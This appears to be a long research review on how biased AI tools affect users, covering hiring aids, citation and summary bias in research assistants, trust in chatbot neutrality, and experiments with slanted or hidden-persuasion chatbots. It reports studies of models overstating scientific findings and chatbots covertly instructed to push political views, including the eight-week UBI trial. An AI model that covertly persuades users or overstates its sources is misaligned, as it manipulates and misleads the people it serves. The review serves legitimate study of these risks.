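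This is encouraging because the recruiters were doing their real jobs, but it doesn't prove that the recommendations made them fairer. The recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on how difficult a vacancy seemed. The system also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, which would have made it hard to learn a preference for men or women from the recommendations. By contrast, participants in Wilson and colleagues' study could see clear signs of each candidate's race.

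### What carries over to office work

The experiments with faces, dots and tissue are most relevant to jobs where people repeatedly make the same kind of judgement, such as screening applications or moderating comments. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax one day and a recipe the next has much less chance to learn a pattern. Suppose a moderation tool flags angry posts from one political side slightly more often than equally angry posts from the other. A moderator who sees thousands of its decisions might start to find that side's posts more offensive. However, no experiment described here tested political judgements, and people may be more alert to a political bias than to an error about dots.

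The stakes were also low. Participants in the face and dot experiments earned a bonus of at most £2 and had to judge images that disappeared within a second, so it was reasonable to rely on an algorithm. A doctor or recruiter has more time and more responsibility for the result, and may check more carefully. But difficulty doesn't fully explain this reliance, since people in the tissue experiment could do the task almost perfectly without help and still followed the AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

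Workplaces differ in how easily people can discover a mistake. A bank will often hear from a customer whose payment it wrongly blocked, but an employer rarely finds out that a rejected applicant would have done the job well. A bias learned from a hiring tool could therefore go uncorrected for years.

Whether a learned bias would last that long is unknown. The tissue experiment took about 13 minutes, and Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that they don't know how long the effects they found last. The first participants in the face experiment lost most of their initial bias within 100 groups of faces, without any help, and a bias learned from an AI might fade in the same way once a person stops using it. But someone who uses the tool every working day would have little time to lose the bias before the next day's work renewed it.

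## AI tools for finding and summarising research

A biased hiring tool affects the people it screens, while bias in an AI research assistant can affect published papers, which other researchers, journalists and AI tools then use as sources. Researchers use these assistants to find papers, choose references, summarise findings and label data, and bias can enter at each step.

### Finding papers

There is little direct evidence on which papers AI search tools bring to researchers' attention. The best evidence comes from a change in February 2023, when Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 246 million views and downloads from arXiv, a large online archive of research papers. It compared what visitors from Bing and Google opened before and after the change. Relative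 to Google's visitors, Bing's began to open books 26.3% more often, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations.

This suggests that AI search broadened people's reading, but the records show only that a visitor came from Bing, not whether they used the chatbot. People who moved to Bing to try the chatbot may also have had different interests from those who stayed with Google.

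The way an abstract is written may also influence which search results an assistant chooses. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models write a new abstract for each of 100 scientific papers. They then showed models the original and new abstracts as if they belonged to different papers and asked which paper to recommend for a literature review. The models chose GPT-4's abstract 78% of the time, while human raters preferred it 61% of the time. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, the figures were 60% and 49%.

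The human ratings help check whether GPT-4 simply wrote better abstracts, but only six people rated the papers, and all the models are now old. If current models have the same preference, it would help researchers who write with AI, but it would favour one side of a scientific dispute only if that side used AI more.

### Choosing what to cite

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models. Among the references that matched real papers, the median number of citations ranged from 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields they came from. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because human authors also cite famous papers far more often than typical ones.

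A fairer test compares a model's references with the ones human authors chose. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, asking GPT-4o to suggest references from memory. It suggested about 275,000 references for 10,000 papers, according to the same group's follow-up, *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (Mobini, Holst and colleagues). The model's choices resembled human ones but favoured highly cited papers more strongly.

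*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences in 2025. The researchers removed each sentence that cited other work, showed the models the sentences on either side, and asked them to write a replacement with the same number of references. The papers GPT-5.1 cited in support of a claim typically had about 3.6 times as many citations as the papers that human authors cited for the same purpose.

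The models were also less critical than the human authors. Humans disagreed with the cited work or presented it as a rival in 19% of citations, and used it as support in 21%. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 14% and 41%. Where the human author had written a critical sentence, GPT-5.1 wrote a supportive one 29% of the time, and giving it web search made hardly any difference. A literature review written this way could make a disputed finding look widely accepted, even if every reference is real.

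Human authors are more biased than the models towards citing themselves and people they have worked with. Among citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through past collaborations, such citations made up 7% to 10% for human authors and less than 2% for every model. An assistant may therefore point researchers to papers by people outside their own circle, though those papers are likely to be well known already.

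Whether such biases add up across a field depends partly on whether different models favour the same papers. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested this with 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 120 real papers on one topic in machine learning. For each task, a model saw the titles and abstracts of 30 randomly chosen papers and wrote a short piece that could cite at most ten. The researchers replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts, so the models couldn't choose papers because they looked prestigious.

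The 12 most popular papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with about 16% if the model had chosen at random. Models from different companies favoured the same papers almost as consistently as models from the same company did. Even the best mixture of models kept 55% of the excess concentration. Using several companies' assistants would therefore probably leave much of the excess in place.

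Eight experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices looked random. We can't conclude much from this about experts in general, because one of them completed 41 of the 53 lists. Random choice isn't an ideal standard either, because some papers are more useful than others. When the models weren't limited to ten papers, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 and showed no clear favourites.

The researchers then repeatedly added the models' own reviews and essays to the pool. By the end, the 120 original papers made up about 8% of the pool but received 15.6% of the citations. The models did not favour model-written work in this experiment, unlike in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues. This may be because a short review offered less to cite than a research paper.

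### Overstating what a paper found

In one clinical trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, so a reader could take it as a general claim about the drug.

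The example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied to a whole category of people or things without saying how many, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained at least one such conclusion.

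| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. They describe Claude as an exception because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised conclusions as the abstracts contained, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may well have had a weaker form of the same bias.

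Human writers overstate findings too. The researchers compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for the AI models as for the experts. Those experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have overstated the findings more often than they did.

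Some of the changes are harmless. For example, few readers would be misled by "surgery is associated with a lower risk of cancer" in place of "was associated". The study also didn't check whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The newest models it tested date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Overstatement can strengthen a finding that a treatment works or a finding that it doesn't, so it doesn't favour one side of a debate by itself. It favours one side when most of the summarised papers support that side. For instance, if journals publish more successful trials than failed ones, a tool that leaves out qualifications will make treatments in general look better than they are.

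### Labelling data

Social scientists often sort thousands of texts into categories, for example to find out whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. People used to do this by hand, but many researchers now use an LLM. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether using an LLM affects the conclusions. They used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published research, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups and compared the results with those from human labels.

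The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the smallest ones in about half. A conclusion was wrong if it missed a difference that the human labels showed, reported a difference that they didn't show, or reversed the direction of a difference. Missed differences were the most common error. Random guessing would be wrong about 62% of the time.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem. A result counts as an error if it is just statistically significant with human labels and just misses significance with AI labels, even if the two estimates are almost the same. Error rates came close to 70% for results near the significance threshold.

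The risk varied widely by task. It was about 5% for detecting humour, but exceeded 65% for some models when they classified political ideology or how a text framed an issue. Researchers need labels for ideology and framing when they study contested questions. Random mistakes by a model will usually hide a real difference between two parties. But if the model more readily labels one party's posts as hostile, it can create a difference that doesn't exist, and a second team that uses the same model may appear to confirm it.

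A researcher could also exploit this deliberately. By choosing among the models and a few wordings of the instructions, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reverse 68% of the real differences. Using only 100 human labels gave some protection, keeping the rate of false findings to around 10%, though a sample that small will miss many real differences. The study dates from September 2025, so it doesn't cover current models. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but accuracy explained much less of the variation in risk than the type of task did.

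### Has research become narrower?

If many researchers relied on assistants that tended to recommend the same papers, they might study a narrower range of topics. The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to identify 310,957 of these papers, or 0.75%, as using AI.

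Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which works like a position on a map where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide an area different samples of papers covered. The typical area was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't. The researchers also checked how often papers that cited the same earlier work cited one another. This happened 22% less often when the earlier work had used AI, which suggests that more people were working on the same problem without building on each other's results.

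The 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers, one of which makes up less than 1% of the total, so the range of topics across science as a whole could have grown throughout the period. A University of Chicago article on the study nevertheless describes the figure as a reduction in the topics scientists study overall.

The study also provides little evidence about biased research assistants. Most of the AI it covers consists of older methods for analysing data, such as programs that classify images. A biologist who let ChatGPT choose all her references would not count as an AI user unless her paper's title or abstract mentioned AI. The older methods need a lot of data, and Hao and colleagues found that AI papers were concentrated in areas where data was plentiful. That could explain the narrower range even if no tool had recommended any papers. Productive scientists may also have been quicker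 to adopt AI. The researchers adjusted for early-career differences but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Research on the period since ChatGPT's release has found little sign of a general narrowing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the technical terms in pairs of papers, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the average difference between two papers hardly changed. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before 2022, and the trend has slowed slightly since 2021. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more similar after 2022, but this was largely because journals had introduced standard statements about licences and authors' roles. Most of the change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. Their measure is fairly crude,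 because two randomly chosen papers have almost nothing in common to begin with, and it could miss a narrowing within a small specialty.

AI can also broaden research. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known.

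Models favour famous papers in tests, but citation records don't show the same preference. Kusumegi and colleagues identified researchers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing and tracked which papers they cited up to mid-2024. Compared with other researchers, they began citing slightly newer work after adopting AI, but not more famous work. One reason may be that they used chatbots to improve their English and still chose their own references. In the tests, the models chose the references, and this may become more common as assistants write whole literature reviews.

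### From a summary to a policy brief

To see how an overstated finding could spread, suppose 180 pupils aged eight and nine use a reading app for 12 weeks. At the end they read slightly better than pupils without the app, but the weakest readers have gained nothing. The authors report all of this in their abstract.

A doctoral student asks an assistant for a one-line summary of a trial in which a reading app helped every group of children except struggling readers. The assistant replies, "Reading apps improve children's literacy." In her literature review, she writes that research shows reading apps are effective, and cites the trial. A civil servant then asks another assistant for the review's findings on helping children who have fallen behind, and his policy brief recommends the app for struggling readers.

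The student could have caught the mistake in two minutes by reading the abstract. A peer reviewer who knew the trial would probably notice it too, but one with 80 references to check may not open this one. To catch it, the civil servant would have to follow the citation from the review to the trial, and his brief may get no review at all. Once the brief is public, an AI summary could cite it as a government source.

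Peer review may also be getting less reliable. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, after they began to write with AI, which leaves reviewers with more to read. Complex, polished writing used to be a sign of a stronger paper, but among papers written with AI it now goes with a lower chance of publication. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), reviews written by LLMs are already changing the criteria papers must meet.

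The same paper contains an example of a citation that broadens the original finding. People make this kind of mistake without AI too. The paper describes Hao and colleagues as having shown that using LLMs in science raises individual output and narrows the range of topics, but their study mainly covers the decades before ChatGPT and calls its results on LLMs preliminary.

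## Whether users take AI tools to be neutral

People who distrust a tool can check its answers or give them less weight, so the effect of a slant depends partly on what users believe about the tool. The civil servant who asked an assistant about reading apps, for example, might have opened the review himself if he had doubted the assistant. Surveys often don't separate trust in a tool's accuracy, belief that it has no political lean, and reliance on it. A landlord might trust ChatGPT to give the correct notice period for an eviction, suspect that its answers are biased toward tenants, and keep using it because a lawyer costs more.

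### Trust in accuracy

About half of people who see AI summaries say they trust them, but the share varies widely with who is asked and what the question covers. The table compares results from three surveys. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). The 2026 figures come from the same institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as described by Press Gazette and in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

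| Who answered | What they said they trust | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who had seen AI summaries, August 2025 | Information in the summaries, at least to some extent | 53% |
| People in six countries who had seen AI search answers, mid-2025 | Those answers | 50% |
| Everyone surveyed in the same six countries | ChatGPT | 29% |
| People in many countries, 2026 | Answers from AI chatbots | about 20% |
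| Active users, 2026 | AI-generated news | 44% |

Few people strongly trust these tools. Among Americans who had seen AI summaries, only 6% trusted them a lot. Only 6% of people in the UK trust chatbot answers, according to Press Gazette, while 37% of people across all the countries surveyed trust the news in general.

People who use AI seem to trust it more than people who don't, partly because those who distrust it stay away. In February 2026, 51% of US adults said they did not use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Of those non-users, 45% (about 23% of all adults) called distrust of chatbots' accuracy a major reason. A slanted chatbot therefore does not directly influence many of the people most suspicious of chatbots, though they may still hear its arguments from friends who use it.

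When the Reuters Institute asked people why they trusted AI search answers, they mentioned speed, convenience and the vast amount of information AI brings together. None of these reasons is about political balance, although an answer that seems to draw on everything may also seem neutral.

### Seeing a political lean

In the August 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats trusted AI summaries. The two groups differ more when they judge whether an answer is slanted.

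In the largest study of this kind, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers and judge their slant, which produced 180,126 evaluations. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the answers were anonymous, so participants judged the text without knowing which company's model wrote it.

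Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that, for 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. People saw four times as much lean in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated as close to neutral.

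One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. The answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba was that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and participants judged it left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, participants saw less slant and were more likely to trust the answers.

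In *AI's Political Architecture*, on the newsletter freesystems, Hall described a repeat of the study with models available in late summer 2025. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, now seemed the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. By contrast, in the 2026 study by Stray and colleagues, Grok was the only model whose answers did not get more approval from liberals. The two studies asked different questions and may have used different versions of Grok, so neither result reliably shows how Grok answers today.

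People can see some slant when researchers ask them to look for it, but this doesn't show that they notice it in ordinary use. The participants had two answers to compare, but someone who reads only the Alibaba model's answer may not think about deterrence at all. Most users of the biased writing assistants in 2026 thought the suggestions were balanced.

Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that seemed unslanted. This gives companies a commercial reason to remove any slant that users notice. But a company that relied on such ratings could miss other slant, such as the omission of an argument that few readers know about. It might also weaken a correct answer because it sounded partisan to readers. Hall acknowledges that an answer can seem neutral without being factually correct.

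There is less evidence on what people believe about a chatbot before they judge its answers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked Americans whether ChatGPT had a strong or weak bias to the left or right, or was "relatively neutral". Most people who had been told nothing about its bias had no strong opinion. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against their party.

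Democrats have less confidence than Republicans in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no such confidence. A single question about "trust in AI" would not show this difference.

### Using a tool without trusting it

Many people read AI summaries without trusting them much. In the February 2026 survey, 60% of US adults said they "ever" read them, which includes people who have read only one or two. That share is still high, given that almost half of those who have seen the summaries hardly trust them. The summaries usually appear above the other results, so people may read them without having decided to use AI.

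How much people rely on chatbots for politics is harder to measure. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 US adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), other surveys have put the share of adults who have used AI for election information as high as 40%, depending on the question. A voter who asks a chatbot what rent control does to housing supply might not count that as looking for election information, even if the answer affects her vote.

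Most people are uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate. In a survey of 1,000 adults in March 2026, 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents were not comfortable with the idea, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*. With a sample of that size, the differences between the parties could be due to chance. The difference by age was much larger, with 48% of people aged 30 to 49 comfortable with the idea, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and older.

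People also say that they check AI answers, especially on health and politics. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 33% of those who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links. Browsing records from Google searches suggest that far fewer do. Some may check in other ways, but expressing distrust in a survey is weak evidence that someone will look for a second source.

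### The belief that machines are objective

People may assume that a computer program's answer to a political question is impartial because the program has no party, employer or friends to please, as a human adviser might. This assumption, known as the machine heuristic, works well for a pocket calculator but less well for an LLM, which learns from text that people wrote and follows instructions from a company.

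Fisher, Feng and colleagues state in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) that people see LLMs as authoritative and objective but also widely distrust them. Someone can hold both attitudes, for example by thinking that a chatbot often gets facts wrong but does not favour either political party.

The best way to test the machine heuristic is to show people the same material and vary only whether it seems to come from a machine or a person. Glickman and Sharot did this in their experiments with faces, and people deferred more to answers labelled as coming from AI, whether or not the label was true.

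This is good evidence that the label can matter, but participants may have deferred to the algorithm because they expected it to be accurate, not because they thought it was impartial. Judging whether a group of faces looks more sad than happy is also very different from judging an argument about tax. The participants saw only a verdict, so they had little besides its source to judge it by.

DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an LLM reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human. People therefore didn't have to see it as a machine to be persuaded. The AI label may matter most when a tool gives a verdict without reasons, since an argument gives people something to assess for themselves, but two such different experiments can't establish that.

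The experiments on AI search answers and summaries gave mixed results on whether people who trust AI more are easier to influence. They measured attitudes people already had, so they can't show that those attitudes caused any difference, because people with different attitudes also differ in other ways.

### Telling people that ChatGPT is biased

Researchers have to change what people believe about a tool to find out whether perceived neutrality makes it more persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison did this in an experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated how strongly they agreed with it from 0 to 4, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, which the researchers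 had instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

Before the conversation, one group saw only a waiting screen. Another read a general caution that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that companies try to reduce bias, and that answers on contested issues are not definitive. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about left-wing sources and Democrats about right-wing ones.

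The last group read a similar accusation that included facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both also saw a real photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief | Reduction in persuasion |
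|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | |
| General caution | about the same | no clear reduction |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 points | 28% |

The last column shows how much smaller the fall in agreement was than in the group without a message. For the strongest accusation, that is 1 − 0.86 ÷ 1.20, or 28%. The true reduction could plausibly be from 16% to 40%. The share of people who completely abandoned their original belief also dropped, from 34.4% without a message to 22.1% with the strongest accusation.

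The accusation worked about as well among Democrats as among Republicans. Its effect also varied little with how much people trusted AI or said they knew about the topic beforehand. People who had read the strongest version wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their views rather than simply ignoring the chatbot.

The experiment shows that people are less persuaded by a chatbot when they think it favours their opponents. It didn't test whether seeming neutral is more persuasive than seeming to favour the user's side, because no participant read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. Even after the strongest accusation of bias, the chatbot kept more than 70% of its effect, so most of its influence didn't depend on people thinking it was neutral.

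People who suspect a chatbot of bias also learn less from it when it is right. Here the chatbot was explaining what most economists think, and the accusations made people less willing to accept it. They also slightly reduced people's trust in chatbots and their willingness to use one again to challenge their opinions. If politicians keep accusing AI tools of bias, both slanted and accurate answers may have less effect.

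### A warning about persuasion

A warning can work without mentioning a political party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. People discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The chatbot argued against each person's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle of the scale.

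Some participants first read a short warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no clear difference.

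However, the reduction may be smaller than a half. People who weren't warned moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and warnings reduced the movement by about 2.1 points, or a quarter of that. The averages weight the topics differently, so this calculation doesn't replace the published figure. But opinions moved much more on some topics than on others, so the percentage of movement that warnings prevented depends on how researchers combine the topics.

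The warning had no clear effect on people's general trust in AI, which fell by less than one point out of 100. This is promising because it suggests people can become more careful about political persuasion without giving up on AI for other purposes. The experiments didn't test whether the warning also made people resist accurate information, which Orchinik and Rand list as a question for later research.

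### Noticing the bias, and knowing about AI

Fisher and colleagues tested whether people notice a chatbot's slant without being warned about it, in an experiment with 299 Americans, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats. Participants talked to a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. They discussed two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They also acted as a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

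The biased chatbots changed people's decisions even when the bias went against their own politics. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6 points.

Afterwards, 54% of people who had used a biased chatbot said that it was likely or definitely biased. The bias seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who hadn't noticed it, but only about 100 people noticed, too few to rule out a moderate difference. In Epstein and colleagues' voice-assistant experiment, the views of people who reported bias had shifted much less than those of people who didn't. Neither comparison shows how noticing bias changes its influence, because people who resist a tool's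 arguments may also be more likely to call it biased.

Knowing about AI might protect users from a tool's bias, but the evidence is weak. About 40% of participants in the chatbot experiment said they knew more about AI than the general population. Among Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually support, those who said this were less affected by the bias. The other signs of protection were weaker and could be due to chance. Because participants rated their own knowledge, any protection may have come from greater confidence or more education instead. Fisher and colleagues suggest that AI education may offer more robust protection than changes to the models alone, but that goes well beyond these results.

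Other research makes it less likely that knowing about AI is enough to make people harder to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), talking to a chatbot made voters up to 5 percentage points more likely to share its position, and familiarity with LLMs made no clear difference. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested about 15 minutes of training in which people played the part of a model learning to produce text. The training made people harder to persuade and raised their AI literacy scores, but neither the higher scores nor any change in trust explained the resistance. Perhaps the training gave people a habit of questioning what they read, which a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI wouldn't measure.

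### Why warnings might work for chatbots but not writing assistants

When Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned people about a biased writing assistant, the warnings didn't reduce its effect. No experiment described here has tested the same warning on both kinds of tool, so the reasons for the difference are uncertain.

A warning may change what people think of a source without removing an idea that the source has already given them. The liberal and conservative chatbots in the budget experiment used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, but they stressed different aspects of the decision. A participant who distrusted the conservative chatbot might still have veterans in mind when she divided the money. A writing assistant may influence people mostly by affecting which points come to mind, while a chatbot that argues a case openly depends more on people believing it.

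People can also resist a chatbot's influence by arguing with it. Those who had read that ChatGPT was biased argued with it more, and it responded to their objections. A writer can reject a phrase that a writing assistant suggests, but can't argue with the assistant about it.

The wording of a warning probably matters too. The general caution that failed with ChatGPT told people that its makers were working to reduce bias, which may have reassured them as much as it alarmed them. The warning that worked in Orchinik and Rand's study said that LLMs can have motives and may manipulate people. An accusation of bad intent may put people on guard even when it doesn't say which side the bias favors. Chatbots already display a notice that they can make mistakes, but this is closer to the caution that failed. Wording is a less convincing explanation for the results with writing assistants, because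 those participants learned that the assistant was biased.

The chatbots in both warning experiments also argued against what most participants believed, while a writing assistant with a fixed slant agreed with some of its users. A warning may have little effect on people who already like what the tool tells them, and neither experiment tested whether a warning can stop a tool from strengthening people's existing views.

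## An eight-week trial of hidden persuasion by a chatbot

In most experiments on AI and political opinion, including those with warnings, researchers ask people to discuss politics with a chatbot. These experiments show how well a chatbot argues once a political conversation has begun. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 such conversations in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans had researched the issue beforehand and could win £1,000.

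But a company that wanted to change its users' opinions couldn't make them debate a chatbot. Most come for help with things like a recipe, a spreadsheet or a letter to the landlord. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuading people outside studies.

A company could instead have a chatbot help with whatever the user wanted and slip in a sentence or two for one side whenever the conversation came close to the subject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This hidden persuasion has elements of both, because users can read the arguments but don't know that someone told the chatbot to make them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little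 effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion on people who used a chatbot for eight weeks and chose what to talk about.

### A chatbot for everyday use

The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and most other features of commercial chatbots. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Those who already used another chatbot could import a file describing their preferences, so that the new one could tailor its responses to them from the start.

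For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The researchers wanted participants to get used to it before any persuasion began, since people may trust a familiar tool more than one they encounter in a survey. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In early August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to persuade them. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. All three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

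The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have an interest in it. OpenAI's Sam Altman chairs a nonprofit that has studied cash payments as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

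The chatbot argued against each person's opinion of UBI, or for a randomly chosen side if they had no view. It argued against UBI to 903 people, nearly all of them supporters, and for it to 519, nearly all of them opponents. When a conversation touched on a subject such as work, taxes or poverty, the model was instructed to mention UBI "in passing" and add one or two sentences of argument. It could do this at most once per conversation, and had to leave UBI out if no opening came. A second model checked each mention, and if one in the last paragraph of a reply looked forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

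At the end, 2,566 people, 81% of each group, answered three questions about UBI. They then had a short chat with a chatbot inside the survey and answered the same questions again. The chatbot openly argued against the third group's views of UBI and talked with everyone else about autumn.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

| Form of persuasion | Shift towards the chatbot's side | On a five-point scale | Change in a hypothetical vote |
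|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, hidden | 0.034 SD | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point (could be chance) |
| One conversation, open | 0.36 SD | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

For the last column, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour and any other answer as a vote against.

The effect of the hidden persuasion is barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range of zero to 0.069 SD. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers predicted its direction in advance and tested only for an effect in that direction. The top of the range is about half the effect of the single Fox News article on marijuana that Baum and colleagues tested, so the trial's results make a large effect from this kind of persuasion very unlikely.

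The tenfold gap between the two rows is partly due to timing. People answered the questions minutes after the open conversation, but days or weeks after many of the hidden arguments. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the open effect lasted. If about 40% remained after a month, as in the earlier study of conversations with GPT-4o, it would have been about 0.14 SD, still four times the hidden effect.

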